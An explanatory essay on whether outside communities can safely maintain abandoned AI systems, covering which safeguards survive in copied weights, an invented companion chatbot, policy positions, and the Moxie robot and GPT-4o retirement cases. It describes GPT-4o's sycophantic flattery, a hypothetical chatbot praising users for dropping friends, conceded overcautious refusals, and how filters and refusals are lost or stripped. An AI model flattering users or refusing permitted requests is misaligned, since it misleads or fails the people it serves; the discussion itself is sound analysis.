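# Can outside communities safely maintain AI systems their makers abandoned?

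## What is left when an AI system's maker stops

An abandoned (or orphaned) AI system is one that people still use or want, although its maker no longer operates it, updates it or takes responsibility for it. Companies close, run short of money or move on to newer models, and the people who relied on the old system are left with whatever they can get, which may be a complete copy of the model or only a robot that no longer talks. Few communities have yet fully taken over an abandoned AI system, so much of the evidence on whether they could do it safely comes from related cases: patients who write the software for their own insulin pumps, drivers who modify driver-assistance programs, and hobbyists who have made thousands of altered copies of freely downloadable models. In all of these cases, safety usually depends on several parts of the system, and a community can keep the part that works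 without ever receiving the parts that made it safe.

### Weights, fine-tuning and forks

The central part of a modern AI system is its model, which is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. To train the model, the maker uses software that runs huge amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly until the outputs improve. The larger of two models that OpenAI released for download in 2025 has about 117 billion weights in a file of some 61 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model's tendency to refuse to explain bomb-making lies somewhere across those numbers, so nobody can open the file and find a single line that produces it.

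Anyone with the file containing a model's weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without its maker. A model is open-weight if anyone can download that file, and closed if the maker keeps it and offers access only through an app or a programming interface. The standard definition of open-source AI also requires a data recipe, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. Outsiders can therefore copy such a model exactly but may not be able to recreate it.

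Outside communities can still change an abandoned model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a guide that grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, points out that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on people's intent and how well they do it.

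Programmers call a separately maintained copy of a project a fork, and the original it came from the upstream. A hobbyist's fine-tuned version of a published model is likewise a fork of that model. Forks normally get fixes from the upstream, and these stop when its maker abandons it. If the upstream is deleted, whether its forks survive can depend on whether it was public or private. GitHub's help page *Forks* explains that when the owner of a public project deletes it, an active public fork becomes the new upstream for the rest, whereas deleting a private project also deletes its private forks.

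### How makers stop

The most orderly kind of abandonment is the retirement of a hosted model, one that runs on the maker's own servers. The company switches the model off and keeps the weights. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company told developers on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire, and requests to it began to fail on 30 November. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, but some partner cloud platforms set their own dates, so a model retired on one platform may still run on another. The vale.rocks essay *AI Model History is Being Lost* notes that OpenAI uses "deprecated" for models that are gone, while Anthropic uses it for models that still work and "retired" for those that don't.

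Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A retired Claude model could therefore come back, but in the meantime outsiders have no weights to work on. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT had none either. In both cases, outsiders' one advantage is that they can still ask the maker for help.

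Bankruptcy removes that advantage and ends any promise tied to the company's lifetime. The servers shut down when nobody pays for them. The weights become property that an administrator may sell, shelve or lose track of, and users without a copy have no claim on the model itself.

A device that depends on a closed cloud service can fail in the same way while looking intact. Moxie, a companion robot for children, had motors and a microphone in the home, but the company's servers generated its conversation. To revive such a device, owners need a replacement for the maker's servers, and the device has to accept it.

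Sometimes a new owner takes over the service. International Business Times' *Is Character.AI Down?* (2026) reported on the bankruptcy and proposed asset sale of the chatbot company Character.AI, whose users faced this prospect. Whether such a sale counts as abandonment depends on the buyer, who keeps the system running and is legally in charge of it but may not keep its staff, contracts or policies.

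An open-weight model, by contrast, keeps working after its updates stop. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists among the benefits of open weights that providers cannot change or deprecate the model underneath a user's product. That stability appeals to anyone who has lost a hosted model. It also makes abandonment hard to notice, because requests don't start failing and there may be no clear date on which the maker stopped maintaining the model.

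### Which safeguards travel with a copy

OpenAI called its 2025 document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because, it said, other people would build and maintain the systems around the model. It warned that some of them would have to add safeguards to match the protections in its own hosted products. The distinction between model and system matters for abandoned systems because makers generally rely on several layers of imperfect safeguards, so that harm has to get past all of them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth. Some of those layers are built into the weights. Others surround the model, and each of these can be lost in a different way.

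Training can put safeguards in the model's weights. A maker can leave dangerous material out of the training data and then train the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI did both, filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge and teaching its model to decline requests for illicit advice. Anyone who copies the weights also copies these safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release. That is slightly too strong, since the guide also says data filtering has a lasting effect, but it is right about nearly all of a maker's other measures.

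System instructions are plain text that the operator places before every conversation, such as a rule that the model must never pose as a human. OpenAI trained its open models to rank these instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. A copy of the weights includes this ranking but not the instructions themselves. On a home computer the user writes them, so the highest-ranking instructions come from the person they were supposed to constrain.

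Input and output filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check what the user types and what the model is about to reply. Makers sometimes publish one alongside the weights. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says these filters are trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Much of the writing on open weights is concerned with malicious users, who can simply remove a filter. A community that wants to keep a companion or a medical tool running has no wish to remove it, but the maker may never have released the filter, or nobody may reconnect it.

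Account and age controls work only where users must log in. A maker can refuse a child, limit hours of use or ban an abusive user because every message passes through its servers. According to UK AISI, monitoring, classifiers and user bans require control over access, and nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. Model-hosting sites restore a little of this control, but Partnership on AI notes that their enforcement also relies on logins and so reaches people who upload models better than people who download them.

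Human monitoring and incident response require staff who read flagged conversations, take complaints and can switch something off at any hour. The files a maker leaves behind contain none of this. Tse and colleagues add that after an open release the developer cannot see how people use the model, so even a maker that still wanted to respond would not know when to act.

Hardware limits are the only safeguard around an AI system that can last without help after its maker stops. A pump that physically cannot deliver more than a certain dose keeps that limit no matter who writes the software. But a replacement program can remove a limit set in the device's own software.

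Documentation is an easily forgotten safeguard. It includes the system's intended uses, test results, known weaknesses and past failures. Outside maintainers can get the published parts, but usually not the internal incident logs. A new maintainer would most want to read those logs, to learn which of the system's odd-looking rules exist because somebody got hurt.

### An invented companion chatbot

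Suppose a company ran Juniper, a companion chatbot for adults and teenagers, on phones and on a bedside speaker with a physical mute switch. The company fine-tuned the model to be warm and to respond carefully to talk of suicide. It also wrote system instructions, bought a content filter, checked ages at sign-up and kept a small team on call. Then the company closed. The table shows what a group of former users would have in three situations.

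| Layer | Weights only | Weights and server code | Neither: Juniper's manner imitated on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the weights | Complete, until someone fine-tunes the model | Complete, until someone fine-tunes the model | Gone; the substitute has its own training, for other purposes |
| System instructions | Missing unless the company published them | Probably present, if the text sat with the code | Guesswork from old chats |
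| Input and output filters | Missing | The code that calls the filter, though perhaps not the filter | Whatever the group builds or borrows |
| Account and age controls | Missing | The sign-up pages, without the age-check contract or the user records | Missing |
| Human monitoring and response | Missing | Alerts and dashboards, with no staff | Missing |
| Hardware limits | The mute switch works, but the speaker has nothing to connect to | The mute switch works, and the speaker may reconnect | The mute switch works; connecting the speaker takes new code |
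| Documentation | Public material only | Code comments and perhaps some tests | Public material only |

Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes to Juniper at night about hurting herself. In the original service, the filter would have detected the message and shown her a crisis line, the account record would have shown her age, and an alert would have gone to someone on call, who might have changed the instructions the following week. With only the weights, the group's copy can give her the same reply the old model would have given on its own. That reply may well be good, but if it is bad, no filter will show her a crisis line and no one will be alerted.

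Suppose, for illustration, that the trained model mishandles one dangerous conversation in ten, the filter misses one in ten of those, and staff miss half of what gets past the filter. Then one dangerous conversation in 200 goes wrong in the original service, compared with one in ten in a copy that has the same weights but no filter or staff. This twentyfold difference assumes that the layers fail independently, which overstates the original's safety because a message strange enough for the model to mishandle may well get past the filter too, but even a perfect copy of a model can lose most of its protection.

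Having the server code helps less than the middle column of the table suggests, because alerts protect people only if somebody reads them. Unread alerts may also reassure a volunteer who sees the dashboard and assumes somebody is watching it. The imitation in the last column is an even weaker way to rescue the system. Former users may recognise the personality, but the company's tests don't apply because the imitation is a new model.

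How the group makes Juniper available matters as much as what it received. If it runs one shared server for everyone, it controls access as the maker did and can filter, log, check ages and ban people, provided it has volunteers to do the work. Posting the file for people to run at home gives up those controls, but users gain privacy and a copy of Juniper that no later closure can take away.

### What maintaining a system involves

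"Maintaining" an AI system can mean any of three jobs, and a community's success at one is weak evidence that it can do the others.

The most basic task left is keeping the system running. The larger of OpenAI's two open models fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16, so a hobbyist could run at least the smaller one. OpenAI trained both models on a particular conversation format and says using it properly is critical to getting their best performance, so a host who uses it carelessly can get worse results from the same weights. Upkeep is also a challenge for some people who do it for a living. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 24% named ongoing maintenance and updates as a challenge.

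Maintaining a model's safeguards is separate work from updating the model, and updates can undo it. OpenAI's open models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and a community will eventually want to update them, perhaps by fine-tuning them on newer material. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's refusals. The community therefore needs to retest the safeguards after every update, including those it didn't mean to change.

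New faults and attacks also appear after the maker has gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who keep updating their models against newly found weaknesses while attackers keep looking for more. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that, even with makers at work, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. An unaltered copy keeps its built-in safeguards but grows less safe as people publish new ways around them.

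If a community finds a repair, it still has to get it to users. The host of a closed model can update it for everyone at once, but volunteers maintaining an open model, like the company they replaced, can only post a new version and hope that people download it. Even if they fix a dangerous fault in their fork within a day, they can't update copies running on machines they don't know about.

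## Four views on letting outsiders take over

People give roughly four answers to whether a group like Juniper's former users should take over a system. Some would trust the users who depend on it. Others would not release any model that nobody can recall. A third group would let outsiders take over under conditions that get stricter as the risk grows, and a fourth would store the weights and release them to nobody. Most of the people quoted below were arguing about something slightly different, such as insulin pumps, a chatbot that OpenAI withdrew or a new Chinese model, so their arguments need some adjusting to apply to a system whose maker has gone.

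### Let the people who depend on it maintain it

The best-developed case for users comes from people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. They have to dose themselves with insulin, and too much can kill them. Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand founded OpenAPS to share a free design for software that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. OpenAPS estimated in its launch statement that each patient or carer makes about 300 diabetes decisions a day, and that automatic systems were at least three years from approval in the United States. The founders and others like them adopted the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting.

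In slides for a talk, Lewis (2018) said that people often build their own systems when no commercial product exists, when they can't get one or when it isn't good enough for them. The outline of a keynote by Lewis, *Artificial Pancreas System*, describes the choice as one of "net risk reduction". By this argument, home-built software should be compared with what the person would otherwise be doing, which for most patients then was adjusting insulin by hand, at the risk of dying overnight. A home-built system could therefore be safer than waiting for an approved one, even if it was riskier than the approved system itself.

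The founders also tried to limit the damage a mistake could do. They capped doses in both hardware and software and designed the system so the pump would return to ordinary operation if the software failed. At first the system adjusted only background insulin and left the larger mealtime doses to the patient.

More than 10,000 people now use such systems, according to O'Donnell and Quigley (2026), in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*. Developers in the movement typically use the software themselves or care for someone who does, so the person who notices a fault may well be able to fix it, and anyone can inspect the code. O'Donnell, who belongs to the movement, and Quigley take one case as a sign that the community can regulate itself quickly. Some users of a program called iAPS thought its lead developer was releasing updates without enough testing or review, and about 50 volunteers started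 a fork called Trio. But if the volunteers were right, people had been dosing insulin with under-tested software until enough of them objected.

Some doctors have backed the movement too. *Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2022), an international consensus, supports using these systems in clinics and gives health professionals detailed guidance. Still, the pump makers hadn't abandoned their products. Patients added software to working, approved hardware, which is an easier starting point than a model's weights from a bankrupt company.

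The campaigners who wanted GPT-4o back were closer to the position of Juniper's users, although OpenAI was still in business. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, found users who had worked hard to learn the model's quirks and build their jobs around its outputs. Several petitions asked OpenAI to publish the weights. Signers of *Save GPT-4o*, at least 463 people, proposed a non-commercial research licence with "appropriate safety measures", without specifying them. The #keep4o community asked in a press release for text-only weights. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* argued on behalf of neurodivergent people, grieving people and others who had relied on the model in distress. Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, reported 1,234 signatures the day after the model left ChatGPT and cited a precedent from 2024, when Elon Musk's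 xAI released the weights of its Grok-1 model.

Probably few of the protesters wanted to run the model themselves, and many more wanted OpenAI to keep maintaining it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 X posts with the #keep4o hashtag and used a language model to sort them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 42% wanted OpenAI to restore or maintain access. Only 976, or 3.5%, asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights. Wu has not yet checked how reliably the language model sorted the demands, so these figures are rough, but the gap between them is large.

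About 21% of the posts that made demands objected to changes in how the model behaved, including changes caused by safety mechanisms. OpenAI had begun switching some emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. OpenAI saw this as a safeguard around the model, but many users saw it as a fault. A community that took over GPT-4o might therefore remove the safeguard in good faith, believing it had repaired the model.

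Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, would say such users may have a point. In *Preserving Agency* (2025), Pistilli argues that companies often design safeguards for the most vulnerable user and impose them on everyone. For example, a companion that answers any mention of feelings with advice to seek professional help can seem dismissive to someone who has had a bad day at work. Pistilli would rather have patients, carers and doctors design a medical system's limits together. In response to the worry that published safeguards are easier to defeat, Pistilli borrows a principle from computer security: a defence that only works while secret is brittle, because only the small team that built it can test it.

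Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee took this further in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), which responded to a new open-weight safety model from OpenAI. The model checks content against a written policy that a developer supplies. Juniper's volunteers could use it to replace their missing filter, but they would have to write the policy on self-harm themselves. Pistilli and Kaffee point out that OpenAI released the tool without the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. They want public registries of community-made safeguards and shared tests to fill such gaps. Hugging Face has an interest in open models, since it hosts them, but its earlier *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* concedes that openness comes with "less risk control".

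The case for users is strongest when the people taking the risk are the ones a mistake would harm, and when their alternative is clearly worse. An adult who builds an insulin system for their own use meets both conditions. Parents who build one for a child are choosing for someone else, though they have every reason to be careful. When someone uses a general-purpose model for a scam or a cyberattack, the victim had no say in taking the risk.

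### Don't circulate what nobody can recall

Critics of open weights argue that a published model has "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), and that licences do little to make up for this. The three researchers cite reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. They also warn that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident and that standard tests often miss the damage, so even careful volunteers may not know they have something to repair.

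In July 2026 the argument intensified over Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had promised to publish the weights within days. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded on X on 17 July. *On Kimi K3*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprinted his comments in full. Ball was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed companies to release models this good, "given potential risks". He added that he "might be fine with models presenting this level of marginal risk being open weight". He thought such models probably made the world "a bit more dangerous", though not enough for people to notice, and he expected that to change as models became more capable.

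Ball later said he thought the world was approaching the point where releasing the weights of the most advanced models would be too great a national security risk, unless somebody made a major breakthrough in technical safety. "I don't think we're there yet," he wrote, so he was willing to tolerate the model under discussion. Mowshowitz reports that Ball also did not favour banning Chinese open models.

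Much of Ball's post was about economics. He argued that open models discourage investment in AI and could lead to the state providing AI as a public good, which he called a "dystopian hellscape". Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, concluded that Ball's real objection was the threat to OpenAI's income. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Mowshowitz replied that Ball made the same kind of argument before he joined OpenAI. Ball's job at OpenAI is a reason to read his economic arguments warily, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can recall a published model.

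Mowshowitz himself takes a harder line, under the heading "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He saw no sign that Kimi K3 had safeguards against misuse, and thought any would be useless once the weights were released, because the worst person in the world could remove them. Even so, he put the chance that people would regret the release at about 10%, and that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%. His median forecast was a modest rise in ordinary trouble. Willison (2026) noted that by 27 July, the day Moonshot had promised the weights, seven providers were already offering the model through a single marketplace. Withdrawing it would have required all seven, and everyone else with a copy, to agree.

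Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, thinks the critics exaggerate the present danger. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he argues that even publishing the weights of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed many people, would have done relatively minor harm. He also thinks bans on digital products don't work, especially against bad actors. But he wants the best closed models to stay several months ahead of the open ones, so that people have time to prepare for each new capability.

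A model has usually fallen well behind the leaders by the time its maker abandons it, which weakens the objection that its capabilities are dangerous. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and releasing it now would give a hacker little that newer open models don't already offer. But the objection that nobody can patch or monitor the copies gets stronger, because the maker has stopped trying. Another objection is that a model can harm the people who love it. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Someone who agrees with roon will see the campaigners' devotion as a sign of that harm, and won't want them to have a copy that no one can take back.

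### Let outsiders in on conditions

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Parth Asawa and Joseph E. Gonzalez describe a field that is splitting between two bad outcomes, one in which a few companies hold all the power and another in which powerful open models spread without adequate oversight. They reject both, and want decentralised work on AI to continue with safety taken seriously.

Özcan and two colleagues propose making a model only as open as its demonstrated safety justifies. Most models could stay freely downloadable. A model that crossed a danger threshold but was still useful to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could use and test it without holding its weights. For evidence of safety, Özcan's team points to the safety case,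 a structured argument that links precise claims about a system to the tests that support them.

A sandbox could suit Juniper quite well. If a trusted organisation held the weights and ran the server, former users could talk to the companion and help test it, and the organisation would keep the controls that a shared server allows. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that restricted access needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. They expect developers to provide these, but a bankrupt developer can't, so somebody else would have to pay.

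Partnership on AI's guide divides the work of preventing, detecting and responding to harm among four groups: model providers, who train the original model; adapters, who fine-tune it; hosting services; and application developers. The provider is a lead actor in 12 of the guide's 15 measures, but most of the seven it leads alone, such as filtering the training data and choosing a licence, are largely complete by the time of release. Hosts or application developers share with the provider the continuing work of monitoring, taking incident reports, publishing transparency reports and deciding when to withdraw a model, so a successor could take over that work if the provider disappeared.

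Safety testing is an exception because Partnership on AI's guide gives the lead to the provider and only a supporting part to adapters and application developers. A community that fine-tunes an abandoned model has to repeat those tests without a provider to lead them. Partnership on AI also warns that responsibilities can be neglected when many parties share them. If Juniper's volunteers modified the model, hosted it and ran the app, they would at least know that every remaining duty was theirs. If they posted the file for others to run, they would be adapters, and the duties of host and application developer would pass to people who might not know they had them.

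Such conditions work only if someone can measure a model's risk well enough to assign it to a tier. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for doing so, and noted that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The conditions also require keeping restricted weights from leaking. Partnership on AI warns that weights can leak even from a limited release, and a single leak would make a model in the most tightly controlled tier available to anyone.

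### Keep the weights and release them to nobody

Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too capable for any tier of safe openness, and they accept that withholding those models may be the safest course. A company can withhold a model without deleting it. A developer who had worked with GPT-4o made this distinction in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a message to OpenAI's policy and safety team on the company's forum. The developer asked whether OpenAI keeps a retired model's weights, even in cold storage closed to the public, and whether anyone documents how the model behaved, but did not ask for continued access.

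Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights fits this position, although the company made it about its own retired models, not as advice about other companies' models. The organisers of *Save GPT-4o* cited the promise as a precedent for publishing weights, but Anthropic promised only to preserve them.

The best argument for storage is that it is reversible. A keeper can release a stored model in ten years, when researchers may have better tests or the model may be too outdated to be dangerous, but nobody can take back a model released today. Storage also preserves the model for historians and safety researchers to study. For this to work, the keeper has to outlast the maker, protect the weights from thieves and eventually be willing to give others access, and outsiders need some way to check that the weights are still there.

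Storage doesn't help the people who need the system now. A patient can't dose insulin with an archived algorithm, and a teenager who talked to Juniper every night can no longer do so, whether the model is preserved or deleted. Storage makes most sense when the model could harm strangers and its users have a tolerable substitute. Some GPT-4o campaigners say they don't have one. Of the posts in which Wu found a reason for keeping the model, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent.

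### Where they part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that people can investigate. Five questions matter most.

1. Does community upkeep work where lives depend on it? The diabetes movement is the main evidence that it does. A sceptic can accept that record and still doubt that it carries over to chatbots, because a pump has a safe mode to fall back on and a glucose sensor soon shows when a dose was wrong.

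2. Can outsiders test what they change? Pistilli expects many testers to find more faults than one company's team. Özcan and colleagues worry about faults that the usual tests miss. Money comes into it as well: ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, from a group that builds free safety tools, says small developers often can't afford to make their own and find that ready-made ones don't suit their needs.

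3. Do safeguards survive forking? Mowshowitz expects somebody to strip them out deliberately. Volunteers who depend on a system have good reason to keep the safeguards they value, but they may lose some by accident while fine-tuning, or remove one, as some GPT-4o users wished to, because they think it makes the system worse.

4. Does an accountable body make the difference? Restricted access needs someone to check credentials, and storage needs a keeper. The insulin developers have managed largely with informal peer review, though O'Donnell and Quigley report that some of the people who maintain the software have burned out or left to work for industry.

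5. Who answers for harm? Someone who builds an insulin system for their own use accepts much of the risk personally. When a fork hurts a person who never agreed to use it, the maker may no longer exist, and the volunteers may be unpaid, anonymous and scattered across several countries.

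## What happened to safeguards when AI services closed

Very few closed AI services have left enough public records to trace what happened to their safeguards. Three have, and each ended differently. Owners of the robot Moxie received software to run it at home. Users of GPT-4o received no weights, and some built imitations. Character.AI put its whole service up for sale in bankruptcy. Only Moxie's owners took over an abandoned AI system, so most of the direct evidence on whether outsiders can maintain one safely comes from a single children's robot.

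### Moxie after its servers closed

In 2020 a start-up called Embodied released Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten. It was 15 inches tall, had an animated face and sold for $799, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. In December 2024 Embodied announced that a key investor had failed at the last minute to provide money and that the robots would probably stop working within days. Some owners demanded refunds, and others posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye.

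Until then, several companies had handled each conversation with Moxie, as Mozilla Foundation's privacy review *Moxie Robot* (2023) describes. The robot sent a recording of the child's voice to Google, which returned a transcript. Embodied's own software then tried to compose a reply. When it couldn't, Embodied sent part of the transcript to OpenAI and filtered the answer before the robot spoke it.

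Embodied marketed its filtering as KidFilter. Velasco's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* quoted the company's description of it as cloud software that checked every conversation for prohibited topics and kept the robot to topics suitable for children. Embodied promised on its sales page that the robot would discuss only topics parents had approved. Its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, told Fortune (2021) that the company filtered anything "even marginally sensitive", such as religion, and had the robot encourage the child to speak to an adult.

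Parents managed the settings of Embodied's robot through an app. During setup, an outside firm verified that they consented on the child's behalf, which American law requires of apps that collect children's data. The Mozilla Foundation's reviewers also recorded that Embodied encrypted personal data with a key only the parent held, accepted reports of security flaws and issued updates. They still found the robot "kinda creepy" and nearly gave it a warning label. They especially objected that withdrawing consent to data collection would disable the robot.

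In a statement reprinted in OSNews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life*, Pirjanian said some of the company's former engineers were building OpenMoxie, a program owners could run on a computer at home. It would preserve the robot's basic functions and let owners change what it did. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the letter that accompanied the finished program, told owners to install a final update so that their robots would work with it. The servers would close by 30 January 2025. Owners had to connect their robots to the internet to download the update, so anyone whose robot sat in a cupboard that month probably missed the chance.

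OpenMoxie replaces Embodied's servers but still depends on OpenAI's. An owner installs it, opens an OpenAI account, and pays OpenAI to transcribe the child's speech and generate the replies. The setup guide in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a fork of the project, lists daily missions, reading and exercise among the activities that still work, and several newer ones as missing. If OpenAI withdraws the model that the program calls, someone will have to change the code to use another.

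Neither the letter nor the setup guide mentions KidFilter or any other content filter. The guide describes the chat component only as a simple service that gets its replies from OpenAI with a single prompt. The code might still do some filtering, but a parent who followed both documents would have no reason to think so and no instructions for checking. If a seven-year-old tells the robot that she hates her body, she now hears whatever OpenAI's model produces. The model's safety training gives her some protection, but Embodied had thought it necessary to check OpenAI's answers before a child heard them, and the owners seem to have lost that check.

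Owners lost less of the parental control than of the filtering. A web page on the home network has replaced the app, and parents can use it to set the robot's schedule, exclude activities and write their own simple conversations. A parent who can manage the installation may have more control over the robot than Embodied allowed. The outside check on consent is also gone, though it matters less when the child's parent runs the server.

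Security depends on how carefully each family sets up its network. The guide recommends a reasonably secure home network with a firewall, but it also describes its writer's own setup, in which the program that relays the robot's messages accepts anonymous connections. The guide acknowledges that this is "generally a bad idea" when a paid account is attached. If a parent copied that setup and opened it to the internet, a stranger could run up charges on the account and might be able to read the robot's messages.

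Embodied accepted no responsibility for any of this. It supplied the program "as is", without support, updates or patches, and would not guarantee that it complied with consumer protection rules. Owners had to work out whether their use was legal. The company directed them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video for help. It named no maintainer and left further work to whoever in the community chose to do it. DeSciL has published no releases of its fork, and its guide does not list past safety faults or explain how to report a harmful conversation. A revived Moxie could therefore say something damaging to a child without other families hearing of it, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that the robots are safe.

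*Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) examined Embodied's public statements and owners' online reactions. It concluded that the company had not planned a proper ending, and that parents were left to carry the emotional and technical burdens and explain the closure. With OpenMoxie, the same parents would also have to do the work of a safety team by choosing the model, writing its instructions, listening for bad replies and deciding when to switch the robot off. A software engineer might manage that for one child, but many of the families who bought a finished product for $799 could not.

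### GPT-4o and its imitations

OpenAI released no equivalent of OpenMoxie for people who missed GPT-4o. The company first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but after protests it restored access for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the final time on 13 February 2026. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was roughly 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

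OpenAI said it had used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, and that users could now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the warmth. Many of these admirers were not satisfied. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they partly blamed the newer models' guardrails, which OpenAI had added to look for signs of health problems and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o.

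Some of them built their own versions through the interface OpenAI sells to software developers, where the company had announced no changes. These versions kept the original model and its built-in safeguards for as long as OpenAI offered it there, but they lacked some of the protections OpenAI had added around the model in ChatGPT. For example, the company had just introduced age prediction in most markets to identify users under 18, and anyone who built a private chat app would have to find a substitute.

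Other users tried to recreate GPT-4o's personality in a different model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that people were using GPT-4o to train their home-made versions. The organiser of *Open Source GPT-4o* promised two sets of instructions: a "Light Build" for beginners, based on a small model, and a "Nuclear Build" based on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese open-weight model.

Users can imitate GPT-4o by collecting old conversations with it and fine-tuning another model on them until it answers similarly. The result isn't a fork, because it contains none of GPT-4o's weights. The new model learns the tone of the examples, but it learns GPT-4o's caution only if the examples show it. People who loved GPT-4o probably saved few conversations in which it refused them or told them to call a crisis line. The imitation inherits none of OpenAI's original safeguards and has only those of the underlying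 model.

### When users and makers disagree about what is safe

Even if OpenAI had released the weights, the campaigners would have faced a harder problem, because a community that maintained GPT-4o carefully could preserve what OpenAI considered a fault. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it said had made the model's replies overly supportive and disingenuous. Users had noticed the model praising poor ideas and agreeing with almost anything. Many of the people who missed GPT-4o in 2026 wanted the trait that OpenAI thought had gone too far, though they were not asking for that particular update.

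Warmth and flattery are hard to separate in practice. The organiser of *Open Source GPT-4o* wrote that the model "mirrored tone without judgment", and one supporter called it "the only thing that didn't flinch". This may be exactly what helps someone who is grieving and has nobody to talk to. But the model may respond just as uncritically when the same person announces a plan to stop taking essential medicine.

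Suppose the former users of Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, discover that it used to praise people for cutting off any friend who annoyed them, a habit the company's engineers had been planning to remove. The users want to fine-tune the model without changing its character, so they save a few hundred old replies and vote on which new version sounds most like the original. The version that still praises people for dropping their friends will do best, so the volunteers could pass every test they had written and still preserve the habit.

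The users' complaints also deserve weight. OpenAI said in the notice announcing the retirement that it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models, conceding that some of the behaviour people complained about was a defect. A safeguard also fails if it annoys people until they move to a home-built app with no protection.

The petition's testimonies describe real benefits. A medical copywriter wrote that conversations with GPT-4o had helped break a habit of catastrophic thinking, and that a clinical psychologist had noticed the improvement. A volunteer teacher used the model as an "interpreter" with mute teenage students. But people who found the model made them worse had little reason to contribute to a petition to save it, so these accounts can't show whether it did more good than harm.

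Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also thought some users were so attached to GPT-4o that losing it could resemble losing a close friend. Attachment makes such a model useful to a lonely person, but it also makes that person easier to hurt if the model changes, disappears or gives bad advice.

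Moxie's makers and owners had a similar disagreement, although it attracted much less attention. Before the closure, Pirjanian said in IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that Embodied was unlikely to let users add material, because it had taken on a big responsibility for children's development and didn't want people "haphazardly putting content on the robot". OpenMoxie, software from Embodied's former engineers, removed this restriction, which the company had treated as a safeguard. OpenMoxie's setup guide lists the ability to write conversations among the program's advantages.

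Either of them may be right, depending on the family. A father who writes a conversation about a grandmother's death knows far more about his daughter than Embodied did. He also hears how she responds and can change the conversation the same evening. But another parent may download a stranger's script without reading it closely. Embodied's filter may also have been too strict for some families, since a religious family might well have wanted the robot to discuss the subject that Pirjanian gave as an example of what it avoided.

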